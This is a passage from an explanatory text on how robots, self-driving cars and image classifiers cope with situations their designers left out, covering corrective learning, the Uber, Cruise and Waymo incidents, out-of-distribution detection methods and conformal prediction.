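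In a simplified example, the robot considers two goals, staying low and staying away from people. Its owner can push the arm down, away from people or away from the laptop. The best push for each goal has a penalty of 0 and the others have a penalty of 1, except that pushing away from the laptop also moves the arm slightly away from people, so its penalty is 0.8 under the second goal. The owner pushes the arm away from the laptop. With β fixed at 10, the odds become 7 to 1 in favour of staying away from people, though the owner does not care about this. If the robot instead starts by giving equal probability to β = 10 and β = 0, the push makes β = 0 almost certain, and the odds between the goals stay within 0.1 per cent of even.

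The robot can still learn from pushes that its hypotheses can explain. If the owner pushes the arm straight down, the odds in favour of staying low rise to 4 to 1. With β fixed at 10, they would rise to about 22,000 to 1, so the robot's caution slows its learning.

For real corrections, Bobu and colleagues estimated β by comparing the person's push with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knew. A much larger push suggested that the person was correcting something else. In a user study with a seven-jointed arm, this method reduced unintended learning when the robot didn't know the feature that people were correcting. The method cannot easily distinguish a missing feature from a clumsy person, since both make the pushes look inefficient.

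The estimate also depends on the model of human behaviour, which may be wrong. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed in 2023 and 2024 that even small errors in such a model can lead to large errors in the goals a machine infers. A low β protects against pushes that fit none of the goals the robot considers, but not against a push that fits the wrong goal well.

A robot that ignores a correction also leaves the laptop in danger. In 2021 Bobu and other colleagues published a method for adding the missing feature to the robot's list. When the robot cannot explain a correction, it asks the person to guide the arm from a place where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to a place where it is weak. A neural network learns to measure the feature from several of these movements, and the robot then works out how much the feature matters. In tests, robots taught this way needed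 less data and coped better with new situations than robots that used a neural network to learn the whole goal from demonstrations. The person still has to know what is missing and be able to show it by moving the arm, which is easy for distance from a laptop but much harder for a wish not to wake someone in the next room.

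## Self-driving cars in situations their designers left out

The robot arm with the coffee had its owner beside it, ready to push it away from the laptop, but a self-driving car may have only a few seconds to deal with something its designers left out. Designers therefore give the car fallbacks, such as braking hard, pulling over or asking a human for help. In failures at Uber, Cruise and Waymo, the fallbacks also relied on false assumptions.

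### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a point with no crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph, with an Uber employee (the operator) in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the source for the details here, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data. It was published by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents.

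The car, a modified Volvo, had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions, called its tracking history, and a goal typical of its class. For example, the software usually assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

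| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
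| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of the woman. At 1.2 seconds, it no longer could, and it detected an emergency but delayed braking for a second. It sounded an alarm at 0.2 seconds. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

### From a missing category to a wrong prediction

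The sensors detected the woman when she was about 110 metres away, early enough for the car to avoid her. But the software did not include crossing the road among the possible goals of a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's observed speed if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, but it never classified this woman as one.

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her tracking history. Without earlier positions it could not work out her speed, so it usually treated her as stationary. When the classification stayed the same for long enough, the software treated her as a vehicle or bicycle travelling along the left lane, parallel to the car. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, it always predicted that she would stay out of the car's path, although she was walking towards its lane the whole time.

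An object's velocity can be estimated from two timed positions, whatever the object is. If it is at x₁ at time t₁ and at x₂ at time t₂, its velocity v is (x₂ − x₁)/(t₂ − t₁), and the simplest prediction of its position at a later time t is x₂ + v(t − t₂). A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 3.6 metres, about the width of a lane, between 5.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact. The car had measured this movement but did not use it.

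After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, and to include crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a revised version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

Uber knew that people cross roads in such places. It had used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for these pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they encountered such pedestrians routinely. The test cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times. More driving would not have added the missing goal unless an engineer had noticed the gap and changed the software.

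### The suppressed braking

Uber's software limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how abruptly the braking could build up. If avoiding a collision required harder or more abrupt braking, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. If the car still could not avoid the collision within its limits after that second, it would sound an alarm and slow gradually rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

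To stop within these limits from 44 mph, the car had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 19.3 metres per second. The police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 metres per second squared. At that rate, its stopping distance was

v²/(2a) = 19.3²/(2 × 9) ≈ 21 metres.

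Brakes take a moment to act, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly than at 39 mph.

Uber relied on the operator as the main protection in an emergency, but the software gave her no warning when the one-second delay began. She had been looking down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as well. A few months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one.

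Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

### Acting on an unknown object

The Tempe crash is a good argument for slowing down before the software has identified an object. When the software first classified the woman as "other", 5.2 seconds before impact, the car was just over 100 metres from where it hit her. Braking from then at 2 metres per second squared, less than a third of its limit, would have stopped the car in about 100 metres, with no need for emergency braking.

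False alarms are the main objection. If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the car should brake whenever the chance of hitting someone is above about one in 1,000, which could mean a lot of stops for steam and plastic bags. Sudden stops can also surprise the driver behind. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not report how many of these followed unnecessary braking.

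Uber later removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms, but it had also cut its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph. A reasonable compromise is to slow gently for an unknown object that may enter the car's path, and brake harder as a collision becomes more likely. A score that flags unfamiliar inputs could help the software decide when to be cautious. In Tempe, the repeated changes in classification were already a warning.

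### The Cruise accident

A minimal-risk condition is a stopped state in which the risk of a crash is acceptably low, and a minimal-risk manoeuvre brings the car to that state. The safest manoeuvre depends on what has gone wrong. Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, divided faults into five levels. A car with the mildest faults could finish its shift. At the third level it pulled over, and at the fifth it stopped quickly in its lane. After a collision, the software could either make an emergency stop or pull the car over to get it out of traffic.

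On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. Cruise (2024) filed a report with a state regulator that included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The woman landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The car began braking 0.25 seconds before impact and struck her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too.

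The car stopped within two seconds but then started moving again to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet and reaching 7.7 mph. The software was no longer tracking her position accurately and misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but an error in its map made the software reject that position.

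Pulling over may be sensible after a minor collision with another car, but it is safe only if nobody is under the vehicle. One camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not track them. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel had turned differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault. According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

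This time, Cruise's software failed because it had the woman's position wrong. It did not need to identify her correctly to respond safely, because after a collision it treated every object that was not a vehicle as it would a pedestrian. But it chose its fallback using the same perception system that had just lost track of her. Under a simpler rule, a car that hit anything that might be a person would stay where it was until a human had checked, even if it blocked a lane.

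California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise described the accident as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had 829 robotaxis operating in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

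In a filing with the state regulator, Waymo (2026) said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote-assistance agent that it is safe to proceed, and waits for an answer. The agent advises the car but does not take control of it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

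The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so their designers had accounted for dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes the confirmation requests as a precaution from the company's early deployment that had worked in smaller power cuts. The requests caused few problems during the first few hours of this power cut, but at about 5 pm they rose far above their usual level, and some cars waited at junctions for answers. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

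Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area, though not all were at dark traffic lights. The car eventually drove on by itself in more than 96 per cent of cases. The total counts stops, and some cars must have stopped more than once, although SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, city dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's line for emergency services, and emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case. Waymo told city officials that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on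 this line.

### When every car asks at once

A remote-help system for self-driving cars can easily handle ordinary demand and still fail in a power cut. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and ten remote agents. If each request takes an agent one minute, the agents can answer 600 an hour. On an ordinary day, each car requests help about once every ten hours, so the agents receive about 100 requests an hour. If the cars run into difficulty independently, the chance that more than ten need help at the same moment is below two in a million.

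Now suppose that a power cut makes every moving car ask for help once an hour. At first the cars send 1,000 requests an hour, and the queue grows. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue levels off when 600 cars are moving and 400 are waiting, with an average wait of 40 minutes. If the company halves the number of requests per car, the agents can keep up again.

The calculation for an ordinary day fails because the cars' difficulties are no longer independent. The hedge funds had a similar problem in August 2007, when one fund's sales caused losses at the others. Cars can also make the problem worse for one another. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, and such a jam may be hard to clear if remote assistance treats each car separately.

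Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Better recognition of dark traffic lights would not have fixed a shortage of agents, but the software also contributed by sending so many requests and making the cars wait for answers.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in help requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more information so they ask for help less often. These changes should make another power cut easier to handle, but they may not help if an earthquake or a mobile-network failure stops many cars for a different reason. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how many cars it has for each remote agent, so outsiders can't judge how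 large a surge in requests it could handle.

### Recalls and the crash record

In 2026 Waymo's cars had trouble with floods and closed roads. On 20 April, an empty car came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems because the software might slow the car and then let it drive into standing water. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* reports that Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June after cars entered closed freeway construction zones in more than a dozen incidents.

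California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways starting 11 November, after three of them entered a construction closure near San Francisco. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state acted because earlier corrections had not stopped such incidents. Waymo then stopped using freeways in all five areas where its cars had driven on them, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

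Later that month, Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars twice on the same day. One recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo reported 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, with no collisions or injuries.

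Slowing for unknown objects would not solve all of these problems. A closed lane may look clear, so the car has to detect from cones, signs or police vehicles that it must not enter. Staying off freeways avoids the problem by narrowing the operational design domain, the roads and conditions in which designers allow the system to drive. Narrowing the domain this way works only for dangers the company has already recognised.

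Other recalls involved situations that the designers had planned for but the software handled badly. In December 2025, Waymo recalled software that could make a car stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, Rivers reports. If that figure holds as the service grows, the safety gain would far outweigh the harm from the Waymo incidents described here. The figure does not measure delays to ambulances, however, because a stalled car blocking the road has not crashed. It is also weak evidence about rare events that affect the whole fleet. The 829 cars in the San Francisco power cut all faced the same problem on the same day, so they are closer to one test of how Waymo handles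 a blackout than to 829 separate tests.

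## Image classifiers shown objects of unknown classes

A self-driving car could slow down sooner if its software reliably detected objects unlike anything in its training data. Researchers have studied this problem mostly with image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, even if none fits. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to flag pictures of unknown classes so that the system can ask a person or decline to answer.

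### A score and a threshold

Most detectors give each picture a score, which is higher for more familiar pictures, and flag every picture that scores below a threshold. Engineers can set the threshold using only familiar pictures, for example so that the detector accepts 95 per cent of them. The share of unfamiliar pictures that the detector accepts at that threshold is called FPR95, the false positive rate at 95 per cent. FPR95 is 95 per cent for a random score and zero for a perfect one.

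Another measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar picture scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest score. (According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), they also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection".) A classifier's last layer produces a number for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities. The score is the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability:

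max over i of exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, this score separated familiar pictures from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. But the probabilities themselves were misleading, since a classifier of handwritten digits was 91 per cent confident, on average, about pictures of random noise. The AUROC was still 0.90 because the classifier was usually even more confident about real digits.

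Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10, 5 and 4 give a maximum probability of 99.1 per cent, and so do logits of 6, 1 and 0, although the second set is lower throughout. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, kept this information by using the energy

E(x) = −T ln Σᵢ exp(zᵢ/T),

where the temperature T is usually 1. The detector's score is −E, which is 10.01 for the first set of logits and 6.01 for the second. In one of their examples, a familiar photograph and a picture of a house number had maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. Across six sets of unfamiliar pictures, the energy score cut the average FPR95 from 51 to 33 per cent, though on two of the sets its AUROC was lower.

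Another kind of score uses features, the numbers in the layer before the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculated the average features μ of each class in the training data and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which describes how features vary around those averages. For a picture with features h(x), the score is

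max over c of −(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

This is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. The matrix Σ⁻¹ adjusts each difference for the usual spread. If two features are uncorrelated, a difference of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance in a feature with variance 4, but 16 in a feature with variance 0.25.

### Unfamiliar pictures with high likelihood

A more direct approach would be to model the pictures themselves. A generative model learns a probability density p(x) over all possible pictures, so a detector could flag those with low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail badly. Several kinds of generative model trained on CIFAR-10 gave pictures of house numbers a higher density than the pictures of animals and vehicles they had learned from.

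For one of these models, trained on CIFAR-10, new CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and pictures of house numbers averaged 2.39, where a lower figure means a higher density. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, and the density of a typical house-number picture was about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high as that of a typical CIFAR-10 picture. When the model was trained on house numbers instead, it did not assign higher densities to CIFAR-10 pictures.

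A picture can have high density without being typical. In a standard bell curve with 3,072 dimensions, density is highest at the centre, but almost every random draw lies about 55 units away (the square root of 3,072). A uniform grey picture at the centre would have a higher density than any of these draws, yet it would practically never occur. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the result for house numbers partly to the lower variance of those images.

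### What the scores measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scores will not solve the problem as long as they come from a classifier trained only on familiar classes. Logit-based scores measure uncertainty about which label is right, and feature-based scores measure distance from the training data using features learned to tell the known classes apart, but neither measures whether the image came from a different distribution.

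In their clearest test, the researchers trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 per cent accuracy, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats because the network's training had not required it to distinguish the two, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 0.537. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, confidently labelled dogs as trucks.

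A classifier can also be highly uncertain about the label of a familiar picture. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, show objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to give. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from pictures of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. But the networks were so confident about pictures of stripes, which are not an ImageNet class, that the scores did little better than chance. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) shows both kinds of error for a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on pictures of clothing.

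Li and colleagues also tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Detection based on its scores failed to flag at least 95 per cent of sentence pairs based on image captions, no better than using a random score. This is weaker evidence of a dangerous failure, because the task and the possible answers were the same as in training. If the model judged these pairs correctly, a user might not want an alarm. Li and colleagues say that for mild changes, such as noisier images, handling the input well is often better than flagging it.

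### The oracle test

To find out how much of the error came from the features, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a simple classifier that learned from the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, which a real detector could not do. They argue that if even the oracle cannot separate the two groups, no detector using the same features can, so they call the oracle's remaining error irreducible.

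This claim is a little too strong. The oracle was linear, so it could divide the feature space only with a flat boundary. A curved boundary might do better, so the test estimates the limit but doesn't prove it.

A second version of the test showed that detectors also make poor use of the features they have. When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best separated a given set of unfamiliar pictures, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one set made detection worse on others, so an engineer who does not know what the unfamiliar pictures will look like cannot know which features to keep.

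Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in 19 tests on documents, text and images. Classifiers that had seen labelled examples of the unfamiliar class had AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and detectors without such examples did worse. The gap was small in some tests and large in others. For one computer hardware newsgroup, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.88, while the detectors had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.60.

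Balachandran also found that a badly designed test can make a detector look much worse than it is. One test on scanned documents counted memos as unfamiliar, although the network had trained on them. The detector treated the memos as familiar, as it should have, and got an AUROC of 0.326. When Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the same detector reached 0.911.

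### Outliers, ensembles and larger models

Outlier exposure, a common remedy, trains the classifier to be unsure about a collection of unrelated pictures. When Liu and colleagues trained a network to give such pictures a high energy, its average FPR95 fell from 33 to about 3 per cent. But *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal result of this training is equivalent to a classifier that separates the familiar pictures from the outliers used. The benefit for other kinds of outlier depends on how similar they are to those used in training.

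In Li and colleagues' experiment, outlier exposure improved detection on most of the test sets but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10 per cent on altered or differently sourced pictures of classes it knew. A related remedy, adding a class for "something else", also missed some unknown objects. When they used cups and skyscrapers as examples of this class, the network classified bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters, which look more like porcupines, one of its known classes, than like cups or skyscrapers.

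An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same data, and their disagreement about a picture can serve as a score for how unfamiliar it is. Li and colleagues object that disagreement about a network's right settings should disappear as training data accumulate, even though unfamiliar pictures still exist. They tested this with a Bayesian method on the last layer of one network, and detection did get worse with more data. The objection is less convincing for ensembles of whole networks, because many different networks can fit the same training pictures of cats perfectly and still disagree about dogs, and more pictures of cats would not necessarily make them agree.

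Larger models trained on more varied pictures are better at detecting unknown classes because they learn more features. With the maximum softmax probability as the score, FPR95 on one difficult set fell from 77 per cent for a standard network to 56 per cent for a very large one. Even for the large network, the oracle's error was above 5 per cent, and the best ordinary detector did considerably worse.

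### A detector needs a second distribution

Li and colleagues also criticize generative models. A detector needs the probability that a picture is unfamiliar, which depends on the ratio of its density among unfamiliar pictures to its density among familiar ones. A generative model of familiar pictures provides only the second density.

They illustrate this with a single measurement that follows a bell curve centred on 0 for familiar inputs and on 2 for unfamiliar ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses the true density of the familiar inputs has an AUROC of 0.86. A detector that uses a false model, centred far to the left, has an AUROC of 0.92 because it treats lower values as more familiar. If the unfamiliar inputs were centred on −2 instead, the second detector's AUROC would fall to 0.08.

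In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik defend methods based on this ratio as principled rather than a makeshift repair for generative models. They agree with Li and colleagues on the main point, that density alone is not enough. The difficulty is choosing the second distribution without knowing what inputs the model will encounter.

### When detection can be learned

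No detector can work for every possible distribution shift, because an unfamiliar distribution could produce only pictures that the detector accepts as familiar.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, asked which assumptions let a learner detect unfamiliar examples after seeing only familiar ones. They proved that it isn't enough for the supports of the familiar and unfamiliar distributions never to overlap, even if the learner may use any rule and as much data as each case requires. Earlier work had already shown this for learners limited to fairly simple rules. However many familiar examples the learner has, infinitely many pairs of distributions fit them and disagree about where the boundary lies.

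The problem is solvable if every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance from every possible familiar one. The learner can then accept any input within that distance of a training example. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it will accept nearly all familiar ones. If the familiar inputs also lie in a region of limited size, the learner can calculate in advance how many examples it needs. Without that limit, the number depends on the distribution.

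These results help explain why detectors do well on some tests even though the general problem is impossible. In a network's feature space, pictures of house numbers may lie far from pictures of animals, while pictures of dogs can overlap with pictures of cats. The distance also has to be in features related to the labels. Yang et al. (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out of Distribution Detection?*, prove that detectors trained without labels fail when what they learn carries no information about the labels. For example, a network that has learned only about backgrounds cannot detect a new animal photographed on the same lawn.

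### Vision-language models and missing names

A vision-language model such as CLIP is trained on pictures and their captions, and converts both into lists of numbers that it can compare. It can classify a picture by finding the most similar class name, without training on those classes. Because it learned from a huge range of pictures, it might have the features that Li and colleagues' small classifiers lacked.

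*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on 655 ImageNet photographs that had been given ImageNet labels but belonged to none of its 1,000 classes. One, labelled as an electric ray, showed a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish. Such photographs are a very hard test because they had already misled the people who built ImageNet.

The best ordinary classifier still accepted 64.4 per cent of these pictures at the threshold that accepts 95 per cent of familiar ones. One classifier, using whichever of 21 scores worked best on each set, accepted 1.2 per cent of a set of plants, 16.9 per cent of NINCO (a carefully checked set from 2023) and 65 per cent of the new pictures. A detector's result on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its result on another.

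Vision-language models can also use negative labels, names of things outside the known classes. The score is the share of the picture's similarity that belongs to known names:

s(x) = K / (K + N),

where K is the sum of exp(similarity/0.01) over the known names and N is the same sum over the negative ones. Suppose the picture of the fish has a similarity of 0.20 to "electric ray" and 0.22 to "Denison barb", and the other names hardly matter. With both names on the lists, the score is 1/(1 + e²), or 12 per cent, and the detector flags the picture. Without "Denison barb", the score is close to 100 per cent.

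The table gives the results for SigLIP2-g, the best of the eight models tested.

| Negative labels | Unfamiliar pictures accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 71.8% |
| 5,000 dictionary words unlike the known classes | 68.9% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of the known classes, written by a language model | 51.3% |
| The correct names of the unfamiliar objects | 6.0% |

Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the model's features are good enough and that the missing names are the bottleneck. This is the best answer so far to Li and colleagues' doubts about features, but it supports their wider point that a detector needs information about what lies outside the known classes. The last row somewhat exaggerates the effect of missing names because its list had only 522 entries, all relevant. A practical list would contain thousands of others that could match familiar pictures by accident.

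*Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) attributes more of the failure to the similarity scores, which it describes as badly calibrated and fragile when the data shift. The two explanations are compatible, but for the new ImageNet pictures, the large improvement with the correct names suggests the names matter a lot.

### False alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare

Benchmarks often contain thousands of unfamiliar pictures, but in use they may be rare. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of OOD inputs and raises a false alarm for 20 per cent of familiar ones, and one input in 1,000 is OOD. Among 100,000 inputs, 100 are OOD and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 19,980 of the 99,900 familiar inputs. The share of alarms that are right is

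95 / (95 + 19,980) ≈ 0.5 per cent.

AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how common OOD inputs are. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves with equal spread, this detector has an AUROC of about 0.96, which is excellent on Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale. They warned that AUROC is not ideal when one group is much larger than the other, and also reported a measure that accounts for the proportions.

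The detector could still be useful if an alarm triggers a response that does little harm, such as slowing a car gently. An alarm raises the chance that an input is out-of-distribution almost fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. If there is no alarm, the chance falls to about 1 in 16,000.

In *A Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ma, Zou and Liu choose a decision rule that controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, as inputs arrive one after another. If the score is weak, controlling this rate can mean missing many OOD inputs. With the same bell curves, a threshold that made half the alarms correct would catch only about 12 per cent of OOD inputs.

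### Testing a whole batch

A detector that is nearly useless for single inputs can work well on a batch. Suppose a hospital runs the same detector on 500 scans a week. In a normal week, the hospital expects about 100 alarms, with a standard deviation of 9. If a new scanner makes a fifth of the scans OOD, the expected number rises to 175, more than eight standard deviations above normal. The hospital would know that something had changed, but not which scans were affected.

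Statisticians call a comparison of this kind a two-sample test. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, measures the largest gap, across all values of a score, between the shares of the two samples that fall below that value. Another approach trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then checks whether it does better than guessing on inputs held out of training. This classifier resembles Li and colleagues' oracle, but it is practical here because the new batch supplies examples of the second distribution.

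Batch tests can also detect a change in the mix of inputs when each input is familiar. For example, if a hospital starts treating mostly elderly patients, each scan may look familiar, but the mix of scans will change.

Batch tests are poor at finding rare OOD inputs, so they suit different problems from single-input detectors. If one scan in 1,000 is OOD, the expected alarm rate in the example rises only from 20 to 20.075 per cent, and the hospital would need over a million scans for the increase to reach two standard deviations.

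A two-sample test guarantees only a limit on false alarms. If nothing has changed and the inputs are independent, a test at the 5 per cent level raises a false alarm in at most 5 per cent of batches, or two or three weeks a year in a hospital that tests weekly. A batch that passes may still have shifted. In a very large batch, the test may detect a harmless change, such as slightly brighter images. A test that uses only the scans cannot detect a change in their correct labels, for example when doctors redefine a disease.

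### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, gives a set of labels instead of just one. The set contains the correct label with a chosen probability, however poor the classifier is.

Suppose an engineer wants 90 per cent coverage and has 999 labelled photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks that the classifier did not train on. For each photograph, the engineer subtracts the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label from one. The 900th smallest result becomes the limit. If it is 0.85, the prediction set for a new photograph contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. A photograph with probabilities of 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for truck and 0.10 for aeroplane gets the set "cat or truck".

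The guarantee relies on exchangeability, the assumption that every order of the 1,000 photographs, including the new one, was equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it. The new photograph's result is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it is among the lowest 900 at least 90 per cent of the time. The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, but the sets will be larger and less useful.

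The 90 per cent coverage is an average over all photographs. Coverage could be 99 per cent for aeroplanes and cats but only 72 per cent for trucks, if the three are equally common. The guarantee fails when the distribution shifts. No prediction set contains "dog", so coverage for dogs is zero. If a tenth of new photographs show dogs, overall coverage drops to about 81 per cent.

The same ranking can turn any OOD score into an alarm with a guaranteed false alarm rate. If k of the n familiar photographs score as low as the new one or lower, the detector calculates

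p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

and flags the photograph when p is at most 5 per cent. It will then flag at most 5 per cent of familiar photographs, on average, but there is no guarantee that it will catch any unfamiliar ones. In the base-rate example, the detector would need a false alarm rate below 0.1 per cent for half of its alarms to be right. Since p cannot be lower than 1/(n + 1), this alone requires more than 1,000 familiar photographs.

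### Keeping the guarantee as data drift

Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues published a version of conformal prediction in 2019 for cases where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels does not. It weights each calibration example by how much more or less common similar inputs have become. If the share of elderly patients doubles, each elderly patient's scan counts twice as much, and younger patients' scans count less. The guarantee holds exactly only if the weights are right, and engineers usually have to estimate them. The method cannot cover a kind of input that was absent from the old data, because there is no example to weight.

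Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method in 2021 that does not need to know how the data are changing. After each prediction, it checks whether the set contained the correct label and adjusts the error level for the next one:

new level = old level + γ × (target − miss),

where miss is 1 if the set left out the correct label and 0 if it did not. With a target of 10 per cent and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.9 percentage points, which makes the next sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.1 points. Starting from 10 per cent, the share of misses over 10,000 predictions will be within about 0.9 percentage points of the target, even if the data change in the worst possible way.

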